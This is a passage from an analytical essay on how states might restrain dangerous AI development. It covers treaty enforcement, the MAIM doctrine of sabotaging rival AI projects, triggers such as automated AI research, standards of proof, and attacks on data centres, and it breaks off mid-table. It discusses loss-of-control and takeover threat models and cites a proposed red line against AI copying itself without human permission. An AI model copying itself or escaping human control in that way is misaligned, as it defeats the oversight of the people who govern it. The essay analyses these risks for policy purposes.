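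Some of the draft's optional ideas would have states build the means of enforcement into their own computers. The United States and China could install switches in their large clusters that let each government permanently shut down the other's clusters. Alternatively, new chips could stop working unless several governments renewed their licences. A government that used such a system under the agreed conditions would be exercising a treaty right and would not have to break into anything. But each country would be giving a rival control over computers on which its economy increasingly depended. Expiring licences seem easier to accept, since they could leave older chips unaffected.

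If these measures could not stop a breach, the members could refer it to the Security Council. The Chemical Weapons Convention lets its governing bodies recommend collective measures and take the most serious cases to the UN. Syria shows how much Council action depends on the permanent members. After a sarin attack near Damascus in 2013, the United States and Russia agreed on a plan to destroy Syria's chemical weapons, Syria joined the Convention, and the Council voted unanimously to make the plan binding. By 2017 the two countries no longer agreed, and Russia vetoed the renewal of the inquiry into who was still using such weapons.

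Scher and colleagues say their Executive Council could pass its recommendations to the UN in a similar way. They could make that step compulsory before any use of force against a country outside the coalition. The coalition would give up less than it seems to. If the United States and China both wanted to stop a project in a third country, they would already have two of the nine votes they needed, and only France, Russia and Britain could veto the resolution. If the project was American or Chinese, the host could block the Security Council, but a treaty would not make it any safer for the other government to strike a nuclear power, so that government would have to rely on deterrence.

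## Threats of mutual sabotage, red lines and proof

Deterrence means discouraging opponents from an act by making it look too harmful to themselves or too likely to fail. It needs no treaty or Security Council vote, so it appeals to people who doubt that the United States or China would let anyone else rule on its AI projects. The best-known version for AI is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), which Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in their March 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks runs the Center for AI Safety, a research nonprofit. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang was then head of Scale AI, which supplies data for training AI models.

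### The logic of MAIM

A state that builds superintelligence may be able to dominate every other state if it keeps control of the system, and it puts everyone in danger if it loses control. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang expect a government that sees a rival pulling ahead to threaten sabotage, and if necessary carry it out, before either can happen. The rival can anticipate this, and it has the same reasons to sabotage the government's own projects. If both sides expect an all-out bid for dominance to fail, neither should make one.

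Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) argue in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* that the threat of sabotage is realistic because AI projects are easy to damage. The hardware costs billions of dollars and fills buildings that are too large and too hot to put underground easily. Most laboratories have lax security, and the supply chain for the best chips is fragile.

MAIM's name echoes mutual assured destruction, the nuclear standoff in which each side can destroy the other even after suffering a first strike. But a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack, whereas under MAIM a state would act before its rival had attacked or even finished building its AI. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme. The comparison is apt, but it links MAIM to the kind of preventive force that is hardest to defend in law.

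A state would try milder measures before missile strikes. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang describe an escalation ladder, which MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) summarises as covert sabotage, then open cyberattacks, then physical attacks on AI facilities, and finally hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. Escalating in steps gives the rival chances to back down and lets the saboteur find out whether a milder measure is enough.

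Several other measures are supposed to keep the threats stable. Governments would discuss their red lines, the thresholds that would provoke sabotage, and explain what they would do at each stage. They would place large data centres far from cities, so that an attack endangered fewer people. They would gradually replace spying with inspections. They would also avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that a rival thought they were preparing to seek dominance.

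The advice against heavy protection is the hardest to accept, because a weakness that reassures a rival also helps thieves. Perrigo's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a report warning that new American data centres are exposed to such theft. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends nearly the opposite of MAIM: the United States should make its AI industry resilient enough to ride out an attack. Like MAIM, it draws on the Cold War. Nuclear deterrence relied on leaving cities vulnerable, but also on weapons that could survive a first strike, so neither side had much to gain by striking early. It isn't obvious whether data centres should be left vulnerable like the cities or protected like the weapons.

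### Expectation and permission

Governments could behave just as MAIM predicts without sharing a norm that permits sabotage. China, for example, might expect American sabotage and prepare for it, but still treat it as an attack that calls for revenge. A permissive political norm would exist only if the victim regarded sabotage as allowed under certain conditions, or at least kept its response within limits that both sides understood.

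The original paper left some doubt about whether sabotage was a prediction or a recommendation. Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, treats the paper's central claim as a forecast that great powers will forcibly stop one another from racing to superintelligence. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, complain that the paper is unclear on this point. Hendrycks replied in the comments below their article that he meant both. In his view, AI projects are in fact vulnerable, and states should work to keep them that way.

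The history of reconnaissance satellites shows how a tacit understanding can become law. The Soviet Union at first objected to satellites that photographed its territory, but dropped the objection in 1963, when it had satellites of its own. In 1972 it signed arms agreements with the United States in which each promised not to interfere with the other's means of checking compliance from a distance. Both countries gained from being able to watch. Tacit acceptance of mutual sabotage is less likely to become law, because each act of sabotage harms the victim and gives it a reason to reply in kind.

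Judging by the ordinary tests for customary international law, such expectations would become law only if governments openly claimed a right to sabotage dangerous projects and other states accepted the claim. An understanding between the United States and China alone would not give either country a right to disable a data centre in Japan or the United Arab Emirates.

Hendrycks and Khoja confidently expect governments that grasp the danger of superintelligence to become more willing to accept sabotage for self-preservation. To show how far attitudes can shift, they point out that mutual assured destruction would have sounded absurd in 1930. They also say that states can consider a bid for dominance an act of war, which would make sabotage a form of self-defence. Their political prediction may be right, but their legal claim is much weaker, because building a powerful system is not an armed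 attack and the saboteur could easily be the first to use force.

For MAIM to work, governments' views would have to change a great deal, because they would need to regard some training runs as acts of war. Wildeford and Delaney observe that governments now see AI training as normal and legitimate, and firing missiles at data centres as unacceptable.

### Whether the threat would work

Wildeford and Delaney doubt that sabotage can deter the way nuclear weapons do. A nuclear launch is unmistakable, early-warning systems can detect it, and the retaliation would almost certainly devastate the attacker. AI develops gradually, and outsiders may be unable to tell how dangerous a system is. A developer whose data centre is sabotaged may rebuild it or move the training elsewhere.

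A state can also answer a threat of sabotage with a threat of its own. Wildeford and Delaney read the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review as leaving open a nuclear response to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack. If China took that seriously, it might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear war. The United States could even refuse to take part in MAIM by protecting its projects, hiding their progress and threatening massive retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney call this risky, but not obviously riskier than mutual sabotage without clear understandings.

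They also question whether one country would get far enough ahead to dominate the others, since rivals could steal its models. Hendrycks replied that a lead of a few months could become a huge gap in ability once progress accelerates. He also counted theft as a mild form of sabotage, because it narrows the gap.

Hendrycks and Khoja say that critics wrongly judge MAIM by the standards of retaliation. They argue that a state would disrupt a project because it found the project threatening, so no state would need to survive a first strike, and that the prospect of sabotage could discourage a developer even if the saboteur remained unknown. This answer is only partly convincing. An unexplained failure does set a project back, but Hendrycks and Khoja also want states to use the first steps on the escalation ladder to warn a rival that it has crossed a line. A government will not receive that warning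 if it does not know who damaged its computers, or whether anyone did.

MIRI sets out seven conditions for successful deterrence. A rival must be unable to do the unwanted thing without crossing the red line, and outsiders must be able to monitor that line. The deterring state must be able to communicate the line clearly and must appear both able and willing to carry out its threat. The rival must stand to lose more than it would gain, and its leaders must be responsive enough to costs for that to deter them.

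MIRI finds that MAIM falls short on most of these conditions, above all on monitoring. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang hope that the threat of sabotage will persuade rivals to admit inspectors. But a state cannot credibly threaten to punish conduct it can't detect, and it may need the inspectors to detect it. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and move to inspections later, which would solve this problem if the espionage were good enough.

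The other serious weakness is that sabotage may not stop a project. Even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached, according to MIRI, and AI developers can restore a saved copy of a model after an attack. In the two tabletop exercises MIRI describes, American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other, and both continued more slowly. MIRI's author had not yet seen even physical strikes halt development. This evidence is thin, because the outcome of an exercise depends on what its referees believe about sabotage, but there is no better evidence for the opposite view.

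If sabotage can only delay a project, a determined rival may put up with it. Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, a research organisation that advises the US government, make a related objection, quoted by Hendrycks and Khoja. A state loses its project whether it gives it up or has it sabotaged, so it may as well carry on and hope to keep it. To change that calculation, the other side would have to threaten harm beyond the project. Strategists call this deterrence by punishment, and MIRI considers it much more likely to lead to war than deterrence by denial.

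Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments would threaten only particularly dangerous kinds of development, so a rival could keep most of its AI industry by avoiding those. A rival that persisted would have to spend heavily on protection and would reveal its intentions by refusing to negotiate. They also see MAIM as a temporary measure, which they hope would hold off destabilising projects for some years, until states can move to an arrangement they can verify. That is a reasonable answer to Rehman, provided that both governments can tell dangerous development from ordinary development. It also assumes that they would use the extra years to negotiate, which would be difficult if one had just attacked the other.

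### Stokes on a Chinese lead

MAIM is at least reciprocal, since each side accepts that its own projects may become targets. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), published by the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, also covers the more one-sided question of what the United States could do if China were about to win. Its author, former White House official Jacob Stokes, imagines a world in which artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that performs at a human level on a wide variety of tasks, exists or is imminent.

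TechRadar's *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI* quotes him as saying that the country that is behind could try to sabotage the leading country's systems, and that cyberattacks "might not provoke large-scale retaliation". The last option he lists, which he calls the most dangerous, is to bomb data centres. He also advises the United States to prepare to steal or copy AGI technology if China gets it first, and he thinks China's own alleged thefts would legally justify this. Past thefts are a poor legal excuse, because a countermeasure must aim to end an ongoing breach.

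Stokes recommends an exercise to test when and how the United States might intervene, diplomatic channels with China, and a better way of tracking progress towards AGI, although the headline made the report sound like a call for war. Azernews' *Former Obama-era official urges US to prepare extreme measures* reports his view that American agencies should work out what intelligence would justify aggressive measures. It would be better to settle that question before a crisis than during one.

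Stokes's own analysis weakens the case for the harsher options. He argues that a country with AGI would not automatically dominate the other, because it would still have to turn the technology into wealth and military power, and might fail. If the process took years, the other country would have time to catch up, bargain or defend itself. It would then be harder to present an attack as the last chance to avoid domination.

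*Military strikes on China's data centers?*, a furious editorial in the Communist Party newspaper Global Times, called talk of attacking civilian infrastructure "indistinguishable from terrorism" and promised that China would not let such attacks succeed. The editorial is not an official legal position, but it suggests that an American promise to keep an attack limited would do little to reassure Beijing. TechRadar asked whether China would be equally justified in bombing American data centres. Anyone who proposes a norm that permits such strikes has to say yes, because China has no reason to accept a permission that only the United States holds.

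### Choosing a trigger

A permissive norm needs a trigger, a fact that permits a coercive measure. Hendrycks and Khoja think the trigger can be somewhat vague. American generals have suggested that they might answer a devastating cyberattack with nuclear weapons without saying how severe it would have to be, and no rival has tested them. Laws also use vague words such as "reasonable". But a court eventually decides what was reasonable, and a power grid failure is obvious without a technical test. A government that sabotaged an AI project would decide for itself whether a vague condition had been met, often from secret evidence.

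In a separate campaign, more than 200 prominent people, including Nobel laureates and former heads of state, signed the Global Call for AI Red Lines in September 2025. It asked governments to reach an international agreement on red lines, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. The organisers suggested some things to prohibit, such as giving AI control of nuclear weapons or letting it copy itself without human permission, but left the choice to governments. These red lines are restrictive norms on AI, and a government that accepted one would not thereby agree that others could sabotage its laboratories for crossing it.

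Four kinds of trigger come up most often in these debates. The ratings below are judgements drawn from the arguments that follow.

| Trigger | Visibility to outsiders | Ease of evasion | How fast it dates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training-compute limit | Fair: large data centres are visible, but their workloads are not | Moderate: a developer can spread a run over several sites or improve a model after training | Fast, as developers learn to do more with less computation |
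| Capability threshold | Poor without access to the model | High: a developer can avoid testing or hide the results | Slowly as a statement of danger, but tests need constant replacement |
| Automated AI research | Poor, unless an insider talks | High: a developer can keep a few people nominally in charge | Slowly, but the warning may come too late |
| Harmful incident | Good for the harm, often poor for its cause | Moderate: a developer can delay reporting or blame hackers | Hardly at all |

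A limit on training computation is the easiest trigger to check. Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* describes data centres as costly to conceal. MIRI would set the trigger earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. That would give other states more time to react, but it would also delay useful AI. A computation limit would need frequent revision. Scher and colleagues report that the computation needed for a given level of ability is falling by a factor of three each year. If that continues, a limit of 10^24 operations would in three years permit a system that today needs 27 times as many.

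In *Proving the Negative*, Daley (2026) considers an agreement in which the United States and China would declare every training run above a certain size and let each other monitor it. Data centres would keep records that show whether anyone has altered them, and chips could confirm how their owners had used them without disclosing the whole training process. Daley warns that the information that reassures one side can expose the other's secrets. Better analysis makes this worse, because the tools that catch cheating also reveal more about legitimate work. The agreement also depends on both sides doubting that a small lead would last. If the leader thinks its advantage will be decisive, as MAIM assumes, it has little reason to warn the other side.

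A capability threshold, such as the ability to carry out a devastating cyberattack, is closer to what people fear. But MIRI points out that developers themselves have trouble predicting what their next model will be able to do. A model's abilities can also grow after training, when engineers give it better tools. A foreign government would face the same uncertainties and would have to rely on spies, who may learn only what the developers believe.

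Hendrycks favours automated AI research as the trigger, with thousands of AI systems designing their own successors without human help. He calls this an intelligence recursion. He and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months or years to produce superintelligence, so rivals would have time to respond. MIRI answers that superintelligence might arrive sooner, and that AI is taking over research gradually, so no single step would clearly cross the line.

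The trigger may be close. In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies called on the US government to build the capacity to "pace" automated AI research through international coordination. According to the Institute for Progress (IFP), another Washington think tank, their letter rests partly on the claim that the companies are close to fully automating such research. If the employees are right, governments have little time to agree on what counts as full automation or how to detect it. IFP wants the United States to use its AI dialogue with China to write joint guidelines and prepare ways of verifying them, which seems more useful than making threats over a line that neither side can yet observe.

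A harmful incident is the trigger that fits existing law best, because a state that has suffered damage can demand an explanation and sometimes compensation. It is also the least likely to go out of date. Its great drawback is that the harm has already happened, and the worst harm might leave nobody able to respond. An incident can also mislead, because it may involve an ordinary product rather than the most dangerous project, or someone may have staged it. Developers can also be slow to report incidents, as OpenAI was with the Medicare intrusion.

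Since each trigger has a serious weakness, it makes sense to attach different triggers to different measures. Crossing a compute limit could lead to a request for inspection, because a mistaken request would do little harm. A refusal, combined with good evidence of automated research, might lead to an end to chip sales. None of the four triggers would by itself make the use of force lawful.

### What a warning is worth

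A government also has to decide whether a rival has crossed the line. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's draft agreement uses the standard of "credible evidence" but does not define it. Impressive intelligence reports can fall well short of proof, as some assumed figures illustrate.

Imagine 1,000 sites that a government suspects of illegal training, of which 2%, or 20, are real violations. Its intelligence service correctly flags 90% of the violations and wrongly flags 5% of the innocent sites. It therefore flags 18 violations and 49 innocent sites, and the chance that a flagged site is a violation is

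18 / (18 + 49) ≈ 27%.

The service is right about most sites, but innocent sites are so much more common that they still produce most of the alarms.

Now suppose that a second service of equal quality examines the flagged sites independently. It confirms 90% of the 18 violations, or about 16.2 on average, and repeats the mistake at 5% of the 49 innocent sites, or about 2.5. The chance that a site is a violation, if both services flag it, rises to

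16.2 / (16.2 + 2.45) ≈ 87%.

A government that waits for both services to agree misses 19% of the violations, nearly four of the 20, while one service alone misses 10%. People who believe that a single superintelligence could kill everyone will find that hard to accept. Even with both services agreeing, one in eight of the flagged sites is innocent, which will concern people who worry more about starting a war.

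The answer also depends heavily on how common violations are, which nobody would really know. If 10% of the suspected sites were violations, one source would give a 67% probability of a violation and two would give 97%. If only 0.2% were, the figures would be about 3% and 39%. Two governments could therefore draw very different conclusions from the same intelligence because one assumed from the start that its rival was cheating.

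International courts have not expressed their standards of proof as percentages. In 2007 the International Court of Justice said that charges of exceptional gravity against a state require evidence that is "fully conclusive". In 1949 it had allowed a state to rely more freely on circumstantial evidence when the other state controlled the territory where the events took place, provided that the inferences left no room for reasonable doubt. By analogy, a government that accused a closed foreign laboratory might not need direct proof, but an 87% probability would still leave room for reasonable doubt.

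For milder measures, how much doubt to accept is a political choice. In early 1963, as Daley recalls, the United States wanted seven inspections a year to verify a ban on all nuclear tests, while the Soviet Union offered three. Seismographs could not always tell an underground test from an earthquake, and no scientist could say how much doubt was tolerable. The treaty they signed that year did not cover underground tests. A similar bargain over AI might set a standard of proof for each measure. A probability of 27% seems ample for an inspection, which would also help to settle the question, and 87% might be enough for sanctions, which a government could lift if it proved wrong. But 87% is far too low for bombing a site in a country with nuclear weapons.

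### Independent sources and Iraq

The improvement from 27% to 87% depends on the second source's errors being independent of the first's. If the second source only repeats what the first reported, the probability stays at 27%. Even partial dependence can remove most of the improvement. Suppose both services misread the same pattern of electricity use, so that the second wrongly flags half of the 49 innocent sites instead of 5%. There would then be about 24.5 false alarms and 16.2 real violations, and the probability would be about 40%.

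American intelligence on Iraq before the 2003 invasion failed partly because evidence that seemed to come from several sources came mostly from one. In February 2003 Secretary of State Colin Powell told the Security Council that four sources had described mobile laboratories for making biological weapons. A presidential commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb found in 2005 that nearly all the information came from one of them, an Iraqi defector code-named Curveball, who had made it up. German intelligence handled him and passed on his reports. American military intelligence had already labelled another of the four a fabricator in 2002.

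The commission called the agencies "dead wrong" in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons. Some of the evidence was physical. Iraq really had tried to buy aluminium tubes, which the CIA thought were for enriching uranium. Specialists at the US Energy Department thought, correctly, that they were more likely for rockets. The agencies also assumed that Iraq was hiding its weapons, so they could take a lack of evidence as a sign of good concealment. A government convinced that its rival had a secret AI project could reason the same way, and no finding would then count in the rival's favour.

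Inspectors, a much more independent source, had returned to Iraq in November 2002. On March 7, 2003, Mohamed ElBaradei told the Security Council that they had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The invasion began less than two weeks later. Better intelligence would not have helped much unless the governments that wanted war had been willing to wait for it and believe it.

Two agencies that rely on the same unhappy employee of an AI laboratory count as one source, and so do two allies that exchange reports before reaching their conclusions. Two agencies that use the same AI model to interpret satellite images may share its errors. Satellite images, chip sales records and an inspector's visit are more independent because they can go wrong in different ways. Even so, a developer that wanted to deceive outsiders would try to manipulate all three at once.

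Governments also need to check which claim their evidence supports. In 2007 American intelligence agencies were highly confident that the building at al-Kibar in Syria was a nuclear reactor, but had low confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had not found the other facilities it would need. President George W. Bush therefore refused Israel's request to bomb the reactor, and Israel carried out the strike itself. Satellite images may also show convincingly that a country has built an enormous data centre, without showing whether its owners are training a dangerous system or running a search engine.

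## Norms against attacking AI infrastructure

Iranian drones hit Amazon data centres in March 2026. *Clouds of war* (2026), from the UN's disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes the strikes as the first documented case of a military operation deliberately targeting commercial data centres. Iran probably did not know what was running inside them, and nobody has published evidence that any army was using them. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, has since called for strict international rules to protect civilian infrastructure, including data centres, according to ServerNews' *Президент Microsoft намекнул на создание защищённых ЦОД*. Such rules would put AI facilities off limits or allow attacks on them only under narrow conditions.

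### Data centres in the 2026 war

On March 1, Shahed drones struck two Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in the United Arab Emirates, and debris from another strike damaged a third in Bahrain (RUSI, *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*). The attacks caused outages at banks, payment platforms and consumer apps across the Gulf (Hickey, Glick et al., 2026, *In the Line of Fire*). A second group of AWS buildings in Bahrain failed in April. In September, AWS said it had no options left for recovering data that customers had not already moved out of Bahrain (The Times of Israel, *Amazon's AWS unable to restore access at some Mideast data centers*).

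Iran's explanations varied. In March, state television said that the Revolutionary Guards had attacked "to identify the role of these centres" in supporting enemy military and intelligence work. The Guards also listed 29 technology sites in the region that they planned to hit. On July 21 they claimed a cruise missile attack on Amazon's site in Bahrain and called it a response to American air strikes on the unfinished Darkhovin nuclear power plant, according to AzerNEWS's *Iran says it struck Amazon data center infrastructure in Bahrain*. Egypt Independent's *AI data centers have become sitting ducks in the Iran war* (2026) reported that they also said Amazon provided cloud services for American military intelligence. RUSI's analysts suggest other motives, such as frightening foreign investors away from the Gulf and disrupting daily life there.

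Iran's enemies hit data centres too. On March 11 a missile struck a Tehran data centre belonging to Bank Sepah, which pays much of Iran's military, according to The Jerusalem Post. NDTV reported that American or Israeli forces had apparently fired it. In April, Iranian media said that a US-Israeli strike had damaged the Sharif University data centre that supports Iran's AI platform (News' *US, Israeli jets bomb artificial intelligence infrastructure in Iranian capital* (2026)). The New Arab's *Iran top university struck as US-Israeli war cripples healthcare system* (2026) reported that Israel said it was attacking alleged military infrastructure within Iranian universities. The Sharif strike may be the closest any state has come to bombing another country's national AI programme, but nothing suggests that fear of AI motivated it.

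The Gulf states took their complaint about all of Iran's attacks to the UN Security Council. Bahrain drafted *Resolution 2817 (2026)*, which calls the attacks a breach of international law. It deplores the deliberate targeting of airports, energy installations and "critical civilian infrastructure", but does not mention data centres. Thirteen members voted for it, and China and Russia abstained (United Nations' *Security Council Adopts Resolution 2817 (2026) Condemning Iran's 'Egregious Attacks' against Neighbours* (2026)). China's delegate said the text did not reflect the root cause of the war, and Iran's called it a "manifest injustice". The attacks continued, and in July Bahrain's foreign minister returned to the Council to report 808 missile and drone attacks on his country since February (Arab News' *Bahrain FM demands Security Council action after Iranian attacks* (2026)). The United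 Arab Emirates is considering dispersing a large AI data-centre project and putting parts of it underground.

The resolution supports the general rule against attacking civilian objects, but it is weak evidence of a special norm protecting data centres. In March, Iran justified its strikes by claiming that the data centres helped its enemies' armed forces, which invokes an existing exception to the rule and does not challenge it. The claim of retaliation for Darkhovin did not rely on that exception. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty on the conduct of war, forbids reprisals against civilian objects, but Iran is not a party, and lawyers disagree about whether customary international law also forbids them.

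### When a data centre is a lawful target

The wartime rules on targets apply equally to a state that began a war illegally and a state defending itself. A government with a valid claim of self-defence can therefore still commit a war crime by striking a building that is not a lawful target, and an aggressor's strike can comply with these rules even though its war is illegal. An air strike on an AI project would have to satisfy both the rules on targets and the rules on when a state may use force. This would be true even if the countries had been at peace that morning, because open hostilities between two states are enough to start an armed conflict.

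Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* sets out the test for a military objective. The object must contribute effectively to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. An object that fails this test is civilian, and nobody may attack it. A data centre's status depends on whether armed forces use it or intend to use it. A contract between Amazon and the Pentagon does not make every Amazon building a target. Having once trained a model that an army now uses also does not make a data centre a target if it no longer supports the army.

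Applied by inference to dangerous AI development, the test for military objectives would protect a civilian laboratory training a system it may lose control of. The training contributes nothing to military action, so the laboratory's data centre stays protected even during a war. A laboratory building a system to run a rival's missile defences would be a military objective if the rival's army was certain to use it. As with self-defence, an attack is easier to justify legally by fear of a rival's dominance than by fear that a developer will lose control of its AI.

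Most lawyers hold that an attacker in doubt must treat an object as civilian, and the US Defense Department's manual on the law of war agrees. This presumption matters a great deal for commercial data centres because cloud companies do not publish who uses which building, and RUSI's analysts note that work can move almost seamlessly between regions. If Iran attacked data centres to find out what they were for, as it stated, the attack was unlawful, because an attacker must establish that before firing.

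Many data centres serve civilian and military customers at once. Once an army uses part of such a building in a way that meets the test for a military objective, the whole building generally becomes one. The attacker must still respect proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected harm to civilians and civilian objects would be excessive compared with the military advantage. It must also take feasible precautions to reduce that harm.

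Governments and lawyers disagree about whether damage to civilian servers counts as civilian harm when the military uses the same data centre. Suppose an army runs targeting software on 5% of the servers, while hospitals and banks use the rest. The United States and Israel would not count the loss of the other 95% if no weapon could hit the military servers alone. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) would count it, and would expect the attacker to consider a narrower method, such as a cyber operation that cut off the military user. Under both views, the attacker must count foreseeable deaths from hospitals losing their systems. Inconvenience alone does not count, and it is unsettled whether a loss of service without physical consequences ever does.

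*AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, goes further than Just Security's analysis and calls Iran's strikes likely war crimes. It argues that even a strike on a data centre with military users may be indiscriminate, because a missile cannot hit only the military servers. Just Security's analysis agrees that the strikes were unlawful if no army was using the centres or almost certain to use them. If an army was using them, it says, too little is public to judge proportionality. Just Security's approach fits the usual definitions better. An indiscriminate attack is one that the attacker does not or cannot aim at a specific military objective, and a building used by an army is such an objective. The damage to civilian servers then belongs in the assessment of proportionality.

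Analysts also disagree about how backup copies affect the military advantage of destroying data. According to a Just Security article, destroying one of several copies of military data still gives the attacker a small advantage, which can justify only a little civilian harm. UNIDIR's analysts say the attacker must assess its advantage without regard to backups. On the first approach, an attack on an AI project would be harder to justify if the developer kept its model in several places, since bombing one data centre might achieve very little.

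The defending state must also take feasible steps to protect civilians under its control from attack, which may mean keeping military computing off the servers that hospitals and banks use. South Korea put its sensitive defence documents in a dedicated data centre, so a North Korean attack on it in 2017 did not affect civilian services. Moffet and Travers think that states must physically separate military and civilian data centres, just as they may not put a munitions factory in a residential area. A Just Security article makes the duty depend on what is practicable, and UNIDIR leaves open whether it requires complete separation. Israel argues that commercial clouds give it capabilities that state-owned centres could not.

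### Nuclear sites: Article 56 and the IAEA resolutions

Article 56 of Additional Protocol I protects dams, dykes and nuclear power stations, even when they are military objectives, if an attack could release water or radiation and cause severe civilian losses. A nuclear power station loses this protection only if it supplies power in regular, significant and direct support of military operations and an attack is the only feasible way to end that support. Governments adopted the Protocol by consensus in 1977, and more than 170 states have joined, but the United States, Israel, Iran, India and Pakistan have not. Britain and France joined but stated that they could not promise absolute protection to such installations.

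Article 56 has not kept nuclear plants out of war. Russia is a party, but in March 2022 its forces attacked and captured Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant, the largest in Europe. Attackers do seem to time their strikes with radiation in mind. Iraq repeatedly bombed Iran's Bushehr power station in the 1980s before the reactor there was running, as Israel had done at Osirak. If Iran's account is right, the United States did the same at Darkhovin. In 1991, American aircraft did bomb research reactors near Baghdad that contained fuel, but Article 56 covers only reactors that generate electricity.

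For AI, this history suggests that protecting data centres only once they are running could encourage a frightened rival to bomb them during construction. Special protection would also need a different justification, because bombing a data centre does not release a flood or a radioactive cloud. The justification would have to be the civilian services the data centre supports, or the risk that a developer under attack would hurriedly copy a dangerous model to less secure computers.

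After the raid on Osirak, the IAEA's members tried to close some of these gaps. Its General Conference, in which every member state has a vote, passed resolutions in 1985 and 1990 that treat any armed attack on a peaceful nuclear facility as a violation of the UN Charter and international law. The resolutions cover research reactors and enrichment plants as well as power stations, and the 1990 text extends to sites under construction. They are not binding. They protect facilities "devoted to peaceful purposes", and an attacker will usually say that its target was not peaceful.

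These resolutions have done little to restrain powerful states that believed an enemy wanted nuclear weapons. After the strikes of June 2025, Israel hit Iranian nuclear facilities again in March 2026, as Gambrell and Rising (2026) reported in *Israel strikes Iran's nuclear facilities as Tehran vows retaliation*. In September 2025, Iran, Russia, China and others proposed a new resolution prohibiting such attacks, but Iran withdrew it before the vote after the United States lobbied hard against it. States that are willing to use a measure evidently try to prevent a stronger norm against it.

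### The India-Pakistan agreement

India and Pakistan have a much better record with a short bilateral treaty. In the early 1980s, Pakistan feared that India would copy the Osirak raid and bomb Pakistan's enrichment plant at Kahuta. Their leaders reached an oral understanding in 1985, and the two governments signed an agreement on December 31, 1988, which came into force in 1991. Each country promises not to destroy or damage the other's nuclear installations or help anyone else do so. The agreement covers power stations, research reactors, enrichment plants and stores of radioactive material. On January 1 each year, the two countries exchange the coordinates of all their installations.

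India and Pakistan have exchanged lists of their nuclear facilities every year since 1992, through a war in Kargil in 1999, a long military standoff in 2001 and 2002, and air strikes in 2019. In May 2025 they fought for four days with aircraft, missiles and drones. Rumours spread that India had hit a nuclear site in Pakistan's Kirana Hills, but India denied it and the IAEA reported no radiation leak from any Pakistani nuclear facility.

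The agreement between India and Pakistan has no inspectors, and each country reportedly left an enrichment plant off its first list. It has survived mainly because its promise is narrow and both countries benefit from it equally. Both also have nuclear weapons and could retaliate, so it is hard to know how much of their restraint is due to the agreement. It has at least removed one source of misunderstanding. If an Indian missile landed near a listed reactor, Pakistan would know that India had promised not to aim at it, and India could not claim that it didn't know where the reactor was.

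The United States and China could make an agreement like India and Pakistan's about their largest data centres, since they too can retaliate. Listing the sites would reveal little, because satellites can already see the buildings. But India and Pakistan had each accepted that the other would keep its nuclear programme. A government that thinks a rival's data centre may soon produce a decisive advantage would, by signing, give up what it sees as its last way to prevent that.

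### The UN norm on critical infrastructure

The existing norm that most directly addresses sabotage comes from the UN's work on cybersecurity. In 2015, experts from twenty governments, including those of the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms of state behaviour. Under one of them, a state should not conduct or knowingly support cyber activity that violates its obligations under international law and intentionally damages critical infrastructure. The General Assembly endorsed the experts' report by consensus on December 23, 2015, and all UN members reaffirmed the norms in 2021.

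On the day of the endorsement, hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. The United States later charged Russian military intelligence officers over the attack, which Russia denies carrying out. States have continued to break into one another's infrastructure, and Western governments accuse China of planting software in American utilities for use in a future crisis. No government openly claims a right to do this. The norm therefore still gives states a basis for criticizing attacks, but it does not reliably protect infrastructure.

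The norm could already cover many AI facilities. Each state decides which of its infrastructure is critical, and RUSI's analysts report that regulations in the European Union, Britain and the United States treat data centres as critical or essential. But the norm applies only to cyber activity, so it would not have covered Iran's drones. It also forbids only conduct that already violates international law, and states disagree about whether entering a foreign computer violates sovereignty. UNIDIR's analysts hope that a new UN forum on cybersecurity will discuss how international law and the voluntary norms protect dual-use infrastructure. Governments could use the forum to say whether the norm prohibits sabotaging a training run at a commercial data centre.

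### Whether protection and permission can coexist

A ban on attacking AI facilities could coexist with MAIM's threats of sabotage only if it were partial. For example, the United States and China might agree never to bomb each other's data centres while still expecting some sabotage from each other. States already react more mildly to deniable sabotage than to air strikes, so this distinction would partly follow existing behaviour. It would still be fragile, because sabotage that disabled a cooling system could start a fire, and the victim might regard the fire as an attack on the building.

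Another possibility is to protect some facilities and not others. Article 56 works this way, since a power station can lose its special protection through what its owner does with it. For AI, the usual suggestion would be to protect sites that a government has declared and opened to inspection, and to withhold protection from sites that it has concealed. No treaty contains such a rule, but an agreement could build one from existing parts:

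1. Each member declares the location and capacity of every computing cluster above an agreed size.
2. International inspectors confirm that the work there stays within agreed limits. Because computing work moves so easily, they monitor continuously and do not rely on an annual visit.
3. Other members promise not to attack or sabotage a certified site, or help anyone else to do so.
4. If inspectors find a breach, or the host shuts them out, the host gets a fixed period to correct the problem. After that, a joint body may suspend the site's certificate.
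5. A concealed site never gets a certificate, but it keeps whatever protection general international law gives it.

The practical effect depends on the site. The last column applies general law to AI by inference.

| Site | Under the conditional rule | Under general international law |
|---|---|---|
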